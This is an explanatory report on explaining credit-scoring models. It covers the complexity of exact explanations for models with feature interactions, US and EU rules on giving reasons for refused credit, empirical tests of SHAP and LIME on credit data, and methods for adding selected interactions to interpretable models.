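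Some questions are hard to answer even for models without interactions. Finding out whether an input ever affects any decision is coNP-complete for additive models with short lists of values. Computing Shapley values for the decision is #P-complete for these models, although computing them for the score is fast.

### How interactions bring the difficulty back

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fall between additive models and general neural networks. An any-order neural additive model is a sum of small networks, each with its own set of inputs, and its order is the size of the largest set. At order 1, a program can find the smallest sufficient reason with a number of checks that grows only linearly. The researchers prove that at some fixed higher order, the problem is as hard as it is for a general neural network.

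The proof starts from a rule that refuses an applicant who meets any condition on a list. Each condition involves only a few inputs, except for one that describes a particular applicant completely. Finding the smallest part of her description that guarantees a refusal is a second-level problem. An additive model with interactions can represent this rule:

score = n × (short conditions that hold) + (inputs that match the applicant) − n

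Here n is the number of inputs, and the model refuses anyone with a score of zero or more. If any short condition holds, the score is at least zero. If none holds, the score reaches zero only if all n inputs match. A set of inputs therefore guarantees the model's decision exactly when it guarantees the rule's decision, so a fast method for the model would solve the original problem.

This version differs slightly from the published proof, which requires every condition to be short, including the complete description. That requirement would limit the number of inputs to a constant and make the problem easy. The mistake does not affect the theorem, because counting matches requires no interactions. The theorem is also consistent with the earlier result for small trees, since a vote among trees with three tests each is a sum of parts that each have at most three inputs.

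The theorem does not specify which order is enough, so it leaves open whether pairs alone put the problem on the second level. Refaeli and colleagues write that an exact search needs exponentially many checks in the worst case, but the hardness result rules out only a polynomial number.

### Merging overlapping terms

The difficulty disappears if the interactions form small, separate groups. Suppose a model has terms for {utilisation, history}, {history, enquiries} and {income, debt}. The first two share an input, so the method merges them into one group of three and leaves income and debt as a group of two. This changes only how the terms are grouped, and every prediction stays the same. The search then has three steps:

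1. For each group, and for each subset of its inputs that might vary, find the largest amount by which the group could push the score towards the opposite decision. A group of three has eight subsets.
2. Find the fewest inputs to hold fixed so that these amounts add up to no more than the score's distance from the cut-off.
3. A neural-network verifier supplies only upper and lower bounds for the amounts in step 1, so solve step 2 with both. If the two answers have the same size, stop. Otherwise, tighten the bounds and repeat.

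Adding up the amounts is exact because the groups share no inputs, so all the worst cases can occur together in one applicant. The number of subsets doubles with each input in a group, which makes large groups impractical. A model with few interactions can still have a large group, because 19 pairs can link 20 inputs in a chain, and the method would then merge all 20 into one group with about a million subsets.

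For models with more overlap, the researchers offer a cautious method that uses the worst value of a shared input for each term separately, even if those values conflict. Suppose two terms share an input and contribute −2 and 3 when it is 0, but 3 and −2 when it is 1. The true total is 1 either way, but the method adds the two values of −2, gets −4, and so requires the input to stay fixed. Its explanations always guarantee the decision but can include more inputs than necessary.

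### Nine benchmarks

Refaeli and colleagues tested the merging method on nine public data sets, using models with selected pairwise interactions. They compared it with a greedy search, which starts with all inputs fixed and releases each in turn if the verifier confirms that the decision still holds. The result of the greedy search depends on the order in which it tries the inputs. In the loan example, a search that releases utilisation first ends with two inputs, history and enquiries, although one would be enough. The table gives averages per case.

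| Data | Inputs | Accuracy | Inputs in the smallest reason | Inputs in the greedy reason | Seconds, merging | Seconds, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 14 | 0.8647 | 19.5% | 25.7% | 867 | 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing | 12 | 0.9163 | 23.5% | 29.1% | 243 | 582 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.9825 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 46 | 172 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.8777 | 15.7% | 16.9% | 50 | 10 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 0.6799 | 19.7% | 31.5% | 40 | 1,334 |
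| Diabetes | 8 | 0.7273 | 8.8% | 11.6% | 69 | 79 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.7250 | 31.3% | 66.3% | 216 | 3,064 |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 0.8525 | 18.9% | 24.5% | 183 | 921 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 22 | 0.7405 | 21.1% | 55.2% | 710 | 2,991 |

The gains were largest on the two credit data sets. For HELOC, the smallest reason contained fewer than five inputs on average, compared with about 12 for the greedy search. Finding the smallest reason still took 12 minutes per applicant, even though the model was made of small networks.

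The guarantees are also weaker than they sound, because they cover only small changes in the inputs. A numerical input could change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. When the researchers used the cautious method on the heart-disease data and let the inputs vary over their whole range, the average explanation grew from 29% to 61% of the inputs. An explanation that guarantees a decision "whatever the other inputs are" can therefore have to include most of the inputs.

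On Bike Sharing, they also raised the order of the interactions:

| Order | Largest group allowed | Accuracy | Average inputs in the reason | Average seconds | Cases solved within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.9163 | 2.82 | 243 | Nearly all |
| 3 | 5 | 0.9180 | 2.90 | 914 | Nearly all |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9295 | 3.37 | 3,501 | 31.8% |

The improvement from order 2 to order 3 is about six of 3,476 test cases, which could easily be chance. Order 4 improved accuracy more, but the method then failed on two-thirds of the cases, and those it solved were probably the easier ones. The allowed group size rose with the order, so the accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of higher-order interactions. A model with all possible pairs scored 0.9232, better than the restricted model of order 3.

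The developers chose the groups in these models, so the results do not show that real data produce small groups. In a separate test, the researchers detected interactions in ordinary networks trained on the diabetes and heart-disease data and obtained groups of three or four inputs. The resulting models were less accurate than the networks by 2.6 percentage points on the diabetes data and 3.3 points on the heart-disease data, where the difference amounts to only two patients. These results are encouraging, but both data sets are small.

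### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Unless widely held beliefs about complexity classes are wrong, no method is fast for every model of a given type. Exact explanations may still be easy to compute for a particular lender's model. Barceló and colleagues list this worst-case focus as a limitation of their approach.

The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. If a credit model has 20 yes/no inputs, a laptop can run it on all 1,048,576 combinations and answer every question in this section exactly. Numerical inputs and networks require more computation, because checking even one set of inputs means searching a continuous range. Refaeli and colleagues tried every set of inputs in order of size on their models that include all pairs of inputs. This solved every case in the two data sets with eight inputs, but only 14 of 61 cases with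 13 inputs and none of the 200 cases with 20.

Some questions can also be answered approximately. Counting the combinations that keep a decision is #P-complete for a linear model, but Barceló and colleagues show that a program can quickly estimate the number to any chosen accuracy. They also show that, under standard assumptions, no such general method exists for neural networks.

### Why TreeSHAP is fast

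Computing Shapley values for a tree ensemble's decision is #P-hard, as the table above shows. Data scientists routinely use TreeSHAP to compute them for the ensemble's summed score instead, such as the log-odds, even with hundreds of trees.

An input's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so TreeSHAP can treat each tree separately. As *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains, it tracks the proportion of all input subsets, grouped by size, that reaches each leaf, without listing the subsets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives its running time as proportional to TLD², for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. The direct method takes time proportional to TLM2ᴹ for M inputs. With 500 trees of depth 6, 64 leaves each and 20 inputs, TreeSHAP takes about 1.2 million steps and the direct method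 about 670 billion. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces TreeSHAP's running time to one proportional to TLD.

The average score of an ensemble is the sum of its trees' average scores, so it can be computed one tree at a time. A decision can't be separated this way, because it applies a cut-off after the trees' outputs have been added. The share of applicants above the cut-off depends on which leaves occur together, and no single tree contains that information. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that exact values are fast to compute for the summed output, with a suitable version of Shapley values, but hard to compute for the voted class. A table in *Additive Models Explained* lists the summed output of tree ensembles as hard too, which conflicts with this proof.

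The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities causes the same problem as a cut-off. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, show that computing exact Shapley values for the probability from a logistic regression is #P-hard, even with independent inputs. For the log-odds, each Shapley value is the coefficient multiplied by the input's value minus its average. A random forest that averages its trees' probabilities avoids the difficulty because its predicted probability is a sum over its trees.

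TreeSHAP's speed also depends on how it treats correlated inputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that if the missing inputs must follow the correlations in a data set exactly, Shapley values are #P-hard to compute even for a model that only returns one of its inputs. TreeSHAP therefore calculates a different quantity, which depends on the version. One version follows both branches at a split on a missing input, weighting each by its number of training cases, and another fills in missing inputs from a set of reference cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two give different attributions when inputs are correlated. Each version is exact by its own definition, so a lender who reports TreeSHAP values needs to say which one produced them and whether they explain the log-odds or the probability.

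## What regulators and model reviewers require

US rules treat explaining a refusal and checking a model as separate matters. The law protects applicants by requiring banks to give them reasons for their own refusals. The guidance on checking models mainly protects banks from losses. It calls for different evidence, because a bank that relies on a model needs to know whether it works across thousands of cases.

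### The duty to give reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. Since amendments in 1976, it has also required lenders to give reasons for adverse decisions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes two purposes of this requirement, which are to leave lenders less room to discriminate and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their finances or correct errors.

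Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons. A lender cannot write only that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", according to a passage of the regulation copied in *reg b adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually scored and does not allow the lender to leave out any principal reason. It also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

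The lender does not have to tell a refused applicant how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. But the lender still has to know that the factor raised her predicted risk, because otherwise the factor could not be a reason for refusing her.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers credit scores. A lender that uses a score when refusing credit must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit enquiries is one of them. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (2019) explains that the industry calls these factors reason codes, and treats them as the top four reasons someone did not get the best possible score.

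### The max-points-lost method

That definition leads to a simple method, known as max points lost or points below maximum. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, call it an industry standard. For a logistic regression, it works like this:

1. For each input, find the value that gives the most points.
2. Subtract the points the applicant got for that input.
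3. Rank the inputs by the number of points lost.
4. Translate the top four into reason codes.

If a lender uses the additive loan model and deducts 50 points for each 1.0 of log-odds, an applicant with all three flags loses 50 points for high utilisation, 40 for a short history and 25 for a recent enquiry. The reasons appear in that order.

Regulation B does not prescribe a method. The CFPB's interpretation accepts two, and any other that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken either over all applicants or over those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The choice can matter even for a linear model. The table assumes that high utilisation is common among applicants and recent enquiries are rare:

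| Flag | Points lost against the best value | Share of all applicants with the flag | Points below the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Short history | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Recent enquiry | 25 | 10% | 22.5 |

The two methods give opposite orders. This applicant loses the most points for high utilisation, but most other applicants lose them too. If each flag applied to half of all applicants, both methods would give the same order. A lender therefore cannot assume that max points lost is "substantially similar" to the accepted methods without checking it on its own applicants.

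### Where the method fails

In the loan model with interactions, the applicant with all three flags has a predicted default probability of 27%, so a lender with a cut-off of 25% refuses her. Step 1 now has no single answer, because the best value of each flag depends on the other two.

If the lender leaves the other flags as they are, removing any one flag would raise her predicted risk. Each flag is therefore already at its best value, so she loses no points on any input and the lender has no reasons to list for refusing her. If the lender instead assumes that the other flags are off, she loses 50, 40 and 25 points, as in the additive model. These add up to 115 points, although her score is only 50 points below the best possible score. The top reason is again high utilisation, which would mislead her if she acted on it alone.

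When a response changes direction, two people can get the same reason but need to make opposite changes. Suppose predicted risk is lowest for people with five credit accounts, and someone with one account and someone with 12 each lose 30 points. Both get the reason "number of accounts", which is correct and meets Regulation B's wording, but one would need to open accounts and the other to close them. Software that looks for the best value only at the ends of the range, as is normal for a logistic regression, would also miscalculate the points lost.

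A monotonicity constraint fixes the second problem, because the best value is then at the same end of the range for everyone. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that the constraint also stops a score from penalising a borrower for reducing her exposure, though it does not guarantee that the score is fair to different groups. Even with the constraint, the list of reasons can be empty. Suppose either of two flags is enough to put an applicant in the highest risk group. If she has both, removing only one changes nothing, so she loses no points for either.

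McBurnett and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax tested whether a simpler model could supply the reasons. They built a constrained neural network and a logistic regression with the same 30 inputs, and compared the top reasons from each. The lists differed for 95% of consumers. For one person, the network's top reason was the number of debts in collection, while the logistic regression's was card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four. Among people the network scored at 400, the logistic regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563.

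The 95% overstates the problem somewhat, because it counts any change in order as a difference. The logistic regression was also trained to predict default, so a surrogate trained to imitate the network's scores might agree with it more often. Equifax sells the constrained network, which gives it an interest in the result. The researchers also argue that a defensible explanation must not use any other consumer's data, but both methods named in the CFPB's interpretation use averages over other applicants.

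### Comparing an applicant with someone who passed

Another approach is to explain the difference between a refused applicant and one the lender would accept. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) does this with Shapley values, using an accepted applicant as the baseline. In the loan model with interactions, three kinds of applicant pass the 25% cut-off, and each gives a different explanation of the refusal, measured in log-odds:

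| Accepted applicant used as baseline | High utilisation | Short history | Recent enquiry | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | +0.77 | +0.57 | −0.33 | 1.0 |
| Short history only | +0.95 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.2 |
| Recent enquiry only | +0.35 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |

High utilisation ranks first with every baseline, and none of the accepted applicants has it. It is a reasonable account of what separates her from people who passed, but poor advice by itself. Regulation B requires the lender to give accurate reasons but not to show her a route to approval, so the lender could probably defend this notice legally even though it does not serve the act's educational purpose.

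*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the Shapley calculation does not determine which accepted applicants to use or which input to name. The paper treats related inputs as a block, so a large value for the revolving-credit block could mean high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. A lender generally cannot get a block's value by adding up TreeSHAP's values for its inputs, because the two calculations divide interactions differently.

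### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) states that lenders must comply with ECOA even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders could not tick the closest item on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if it was not the real reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. Nor would "purchasing history" if a lender had cut a credit limit because of the kind of shop a customer used.

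The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. This removed the bureau's explicit position on complex models but not the underlying duty, because the circulars were general statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements of their own. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific principal reasons, and the official interpretation still requires those reasons to match the factors actually scored, even if the applicant may not understand how a factor relates to credit risk. The interpretation contains no exception for models that are hard to explain.

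The 2022 circular reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of methods that explain a complex model by approximating it. That reminder is gone, but a lender that never checks its approximation can hardly know whether the reasons it gives are accurate.

### How well explanation tools work on credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested such methods for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation. They trained four models to predict credit card default from credit bureau records. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while an XGBoost model and a larger network used 652. Applicants counted as rejected if their predicted risk of default was above 10%. Technology companies and the researchers then used nine versions of SHAP and LIME to name the four inputs that contributed most to each of 3,000 rejections.

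Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with very similar values for the four inputs. If the model approved that person, something other than those inputs must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four inputs in a favourable direction and checked whether the model approved the applicant. The results for the complex models are averages over XGBoost and the larger network.

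| How the four inputs were chosen | Similar applicant approved, logistic | Similar applicant approved, complex | Approved after changes, logistic | Approved after changes, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| At random | 27% | 33% | 2% | 2% |

Lower figures are better in the first two columns of results, and higher figures are better in the last two. SHAP did about as well on complex models as on the logistic regression. LIME was better than SHAP at finding influential inputs in the logistic regression but did badly on complex models, where changes that were supposed to lower predicted risk raised it by one percentage point on average.

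Part of the gap comes from how the tools ranked inputs. Two of the three LIME versions ranked them by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, so an input that strongly lowered an applicant's risk could appear as a reason for rejecting her. Two SHAP versions did the same, and for complex models the similar applicant was approved in 15% to 24% of their cases. A lender can avoid this error without changing its model.

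Agreement between tools fell as models became more complex. Two SHAP versions that ranked by positive values shared an average of 2.4 of their four inputs for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. For LIME, the figures were 1.1 and 0.3. Grouping inputs into broader categories, such as "credit utilisation" or "severe delinquency", raised SHAP's agreement on complex models to 2.3. Lenders group inputs in a similar way when they turn them into reason codes, so applicants would never see some of the disagreements. But with only 14 categories, tools will also agree more often by chance.

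The researchers also asked for a set of changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, preferably no more than four. The table gives averages over the tools:

| Model | Inputs | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 44 | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 652 | 62 | 36% |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 137 | 27% |

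One tool got 98% of applicants approved by XGBoost, but it needed 235 changes per person. Even for the logistic regression, 27% of the proposed changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. A tool that identifies reasons well can evidently still fail to find a realistic way to be approved.

The complex models had almost 15 times as many inputs, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the difficulty comes from interactions. An additive model with 652 inputs would also spread its effects thinly, and changing four inputs would seldom be enough. Blattner and colleagues warn against reading the results as an argument against complex models. They attribute the difficulty to the complex ways inputs depend on one another in the real world. They add that the task can be hard even for a simple model, because its few inputs do not directly capture many realistic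 paths to approval.

Because the data provider hid the names of some inputs, the researchers could not test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the reasons it gives consumers. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), developed with large banks, reports that regulatory and technical concerns have slowed banks' use of machine learning in credit decisions. It describes these problems as manageable, though the banks involved were already building such models.

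### Europe and Colorado

European law comes closer to requiring an explanation of what would have changed the decision. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their personal data had actually been used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

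That kind of explanation works better than a ranked list when inputs interact. A lender could tell the applicant with three flags which two changes together would get her approved. Someone rejected by a model with 652 inputs might still need a very long explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The version adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so lenders will need to check the date in the current text.

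Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts more emphasis on the data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that the rules cover decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

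Access to the data helps a customer find a wrong entry that a list of four reasons might omit, but it does not show her how the entry affected her score. For example, if the recent enquiry on the loan applicant's file were a mistake, correcting it would raise her predicted risk from 27% to 73%.

### What US bank supervisors expect

The main US document on checking models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the two other main federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance in force since 2011, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

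The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. The scrutiny a model needs also depends on its purpose and on how much of the bank's business relies on it. A boosted model that decides most of a bank's card applications therefore needs more scrutiny than an equally complex one that chooses who gets a marketing email.

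Reviewers validate a model by examining whether its design is sound, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring its performance as conditions change. The agencies accept that studying a model's theoretical construction may be impractical when reviewing its design. For some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical.

Benchmarking can work well for interactions. If a reviewer compares the two loan models, their predictions agree for six of the eight groups of applicants. They differ only for those with high utilisation and a short history:

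| Group | Additive model | Model with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| High utilisation, short history, no recent enquiry | 45% | 73% |
| High utilisation, short history, recent enquiry | 57% | 27% |

The reviewer has found the interaction without an attribution method, and can use past loans to check which model is right. Among 200 borrowers in the second group, the additive model predicts about 115 defaults and the other model about 54. With 20 inputs there are far too many groups to list, but the reviewer can start with the cases where the two models disagree most.

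The guidance covers tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks, but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Blattner and colleagues cited that guidance in 2023 when they wrote that developers in practice had to show an intuitive, defensible link between each relationship in a model and the risk of default. That is close to impossible for a model with hundreds of interactions. SR 26-2 contains no such test, which makes complex models easier to justify to a supervisor. The OCC bulletin announced that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of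 AI, so their expectations may change again.

### How insurance regulators question models

US state insurance regulators review many of the models that insurers use to set prices. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), publishes different lists of review questions for different types of model. For a generalised linear model, the family that includes logistic regression, a reviewer asks for each coefficient with its confidence interval and significance tests. A tree ensemble has no coefficients, so the reviewer asks for settings such as the number and depth of trees, and for evidence such as variable importance and partial dependence plots.

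The two sets of answers are not equivalent, because a coefficient in an additive model applies to every customer, whereas a partial dependence plot shows an average. In the loan example, that average hid a reversal for half of the applicants with a short history. A reviewer who wants comparable assurance about a tree ensemble should also ask for ICE curves or a comparison with a linear model.

### The case for relying on tested performance

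Some people think this effort is misplaced and that a model should be judged by how well it predicts. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone understood how. An applicant may also prefer a correct decision to a clear explanation of a wrong one. In FinRegLab's tests, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.87 and the logistic regression 0.82, so insisting on the simpler model would have meant misjudging more applicants.

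The argument is fairly strong for a bank checking its own model. Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal errors that a plausible explanation would hide, and SR 26-2 makes this comparison central to validation. But the tests have to cover the conditions in which the bank will use the model. McBurnett and colleagues report that unconstrained networks beat Equifax's constrained ones on the data used to build them, but fell behind within a few months of deployment in every comparison they made. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is a good reason to test on later data.

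Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. In FinRegLab's training data, 45% of applicants had no recorded outcome for this reason. Both loan models, at a 25% cut-off, refuse the group that includes the loan applicant with three flags, so a lender that always followed either model would never collect the evidence needed to choose between them.

A model can test well and still contain a dangerous pattern. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would have passed a test on other patients from the same hospitals, because those with asthma received the same intensive care. Researchers found the problem by reading a model rather than measuring its accuracy.

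Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, however accurate its model is. A lender could show that its model is right 95% of the time, but the applicant still would not know whether a mistake in her file caused the refusal.

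## Adding selected interactions to a linear model and comparing it in assessment plots

A lender that has to give reasons for every refusal can keep its linear model and add only the interactions that matter most. Hall and colleagues suggested this in 2017 to analysts whose linear model performs much worse than a machine-learning model. The machine-learning model then serves as a benchmark, and the lender never has to use it for decisions. The procedure is as follows:

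1. Train a linear model and a machine-learning model on the same data.
2. If the machine-learning model is much better, fit a single decision tree to the same inputs and outcomes, and plot it.
3. Look for inputs that the tree tests one after another on the same path, since these often interact.
4. Add some of these interactions to the linear model, including high-order ones that span several levels of the tree.
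5. Compare all the models in assessment plots.

The article illustrates the last step with a figure but does not discuss any results or specify which data to use. A fair comparison needs the same holdout data for every model. If a large gap remains, the article suggests splitting the linear model into several straight pieces, for example one slope for card utilisation below 80% and another above it.

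Step 3 can suggest interactions that do not exist. If the eight groups in the loan example are equally large, a tree fitted to the additive loan model splits on utilisation first, then credit history, then recent enquiries. A tree fitted to the model with interactions can have the same layout and differ only in the values in its leaves. An analyst who reads only the order of the splits would therefore add interactions to a model that needs none. Fitting the tree to the linear model's errors instead of the outcomes helps. The linear model has already accounted for most of the main effects, so any remaining splits are more likely to indicate an interaction or a curve.

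High-order interactions also add many terms. If an analyst finds six inputs on one path and adds their six-way interaction with all the lower-order ones, the linear model gains 57 terms. Hall and colleagues themselves warn that adding many interactions produces "extremely complex functions".

### Letting a penalty choose the terms

Twenty inputs form 190 possible pairs, and a single tree shows only a few. The lasso is a form of regression that can include all 190 at once. It adds a penalty to the training error in proportion to the absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero.

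An ordinary lasso treats interactions and main effects alike, so it may keep an interaction and drop both of its main effects. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2012) presents a method that prevents this. Under strong hierarchy, an interaction can enter the model only if both of its main effects are in it, and under weak hierarchy one is enough. The method limits the total size of the interactions involving each input, based on the size of that input's main effect. It relaxes this constraint slightly so that a computer can find the best solution efficiently.

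Bien and colleagues give three arguments for hierarchy. The first is that a product without its main effects treats zero as a special value, although the zero point of most measurements is arbitrary. The second, from the statistician David Cox, is that inputs with large main effects are more likely to have appreciable interactions. The third is that hierarchy tends to reduce the number of inputs someone has to collect for every new case. Six coefficients can involve as few as three inputs (three main effects and three pairs) or as many as 12 (six separate pairs). Bien and colleagues tested this third argument on 572 olive oil samples, using eight fatty acids to predict whether an oil came from Southern Apulia. With five coefficients, the hierarchical model needed four of the acids on average, compared with six for the ordinary lasso.

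The argument about zero is weaker for yes/no flags, where zero has a clear meaning. The loan formula contains ABC but neither AC nor BC, yet it describes the eight groups sensibly. Hierarchy also makes it harder to include interactions like exclusive-or, which have no main effects to provide a budget.

A milder approach penalises interactions more heavily than main effects, so that interactions need stronger evidence to enter the model. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black-Box Counterparts?* (2024) describes one such method, the sparsity-ranked lasso.

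### Penalised logistic tree regression

The lasso methods above use products of the original inputs, which suit gradual changes better than thresholds. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, proposed penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR), which takes its extra terms from very small trees:

1. For each input, fit a tree with one split. This gives a yes/no term such as "utilisation is above 80%".
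2. For each pair of inputs, fit a tree with two splits. This gives a term such as "utilisation is below 80% and the borrower has missed more than two payments".
3. Put the original inputs and all the new terms into a logistic regression with a penalty that removes most of them.

A tree with two splits has three leaves, two of which involve both inputs. *GAM(L)A* (2022) explains that PLTR keeps only one of these two because the other would be redundant. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the version that also keeps the original inputs. With 20 inputs, that regression starts with the inputs themselves, 20 thresholds and 190 pair terms.

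Dumitrescu and colleagues report that PLTR predicted default significantly better than logistic regression on four real data sets and was competitive with a random forest. Each selected term is easy to put into words, but the model's predictions jump suddenly, as a decision tree's do.

A lender can also leave the logistic regression as it is and add a separate correction to its prediction. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses a second model trained on the regression's errors, and weights the correction according to how uncertain the regression's prediction is for each applicant. The paper does not claim that this method predicts better than PLTR. The advantage is that an auditor can see how much of each prediction comes from the correction, though the correction itself may be hard to explain.

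### Explainable boosting machines and their pair search

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) replaces a linear model's fixed coefficients with curves and adds a limited number of pairwise interactions. The pneumonia model with ten pairs was an EBM. The training algorithm first cycles through the inputs many times, adding a small tree for one input at each step. It then does the same for selected pairs, fitting the trees to the remaining errors. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced a widely used software version, explains that each step is so small that the order of the inputs does not matter. After training, the algorithm combines the trees for each input or pair into a lookup table, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that a prediction only requires adding up the relevant entries.

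To select the pairs, the algorithm uses a search called FAST, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. For each pair of inputs, it works as follows:

1. Choose one cut-off for each input, which divides the cases into four quadrants.
2. Predict the remaining error in each quadrant by its average, and measure how much this reduces the total squared error.
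3. Repeat for all combinations of cut-offs and keep the best result as the pair's score.

The search is fast because it stores running totals instead of going through the data again for every combination of cut-offs. It can also find an exclusive-or between two flags, which a tree that chooses one split at a time may miss.

Correlated inputs can make a pair appear to interact when it doesn't. Lou and colleagues give the example of a formula in which x₂ interacts with x₃ but not with x₁. If x₁ and x₃ are highly correlated, x₁ and x₂ can look like an interacting pair. Refitting the whole model after adding each pair would reduce the problem, but it takes too long on large data sets.

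FAST also considers only pairs of features. Even a logistic model with all three pairwise interactions would get the most important case in the loan example wrong. For applicants with a short history and a recent enquiry, it would predict a default risk of 28% without high utilisation and 32% with it. The true figures are 33% and 27%, so the model reverses the direction of the effect.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called TabDistill. The method starts with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on a large number of synthetic tables, and uses SPEX to find the interactions behind its predictions. It then adds the most frequent ones, with up to three inputs each, to an EBM. Across small data sets with numerical outcomes, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 among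 nine selection methods, compared with 4.6 for FAST. Seven of the nine were versions of TabDistill, so the ranks are weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

Their stability test matters more to a lender. They selected eight interactions using between 100 and 400 samples and compared them with the eight selected using 500. With FAST, the two sets overlapped by only 55% to 60%, and with TabDistill by 60% to 88%. A lender that retrains its model on slightly different data may therefore have to explain a different set of interactions, even if the model predicts equally well.

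### GAMI models

*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) uses the name GAMI (generalised additive models with interactions) for all models made of one-input curves and pairwise interactions. EBMs are one kind, and GAMI-Net is another. GAMI-Net uses a small neural network for each curve and each pair, drops unimportant parts, and allows a pair only if at least one of its main effects is in the model. It also penalises overlap between a pair and its main effects, and the software can add a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction.

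Hu, Nair and colleagues propose a third kind, GAMI-Lin-T, whose trees fit a linear function in each leaf instead of a constant, which makes the curves smoother. GAMI-Lin-T also replaces FAST's four quadrants with a more flexible tree for each pair, and purifies the result. In their tests, GAMI-Lin-T and GAMI-Net performed about equally well, and both were generally better than EBM.

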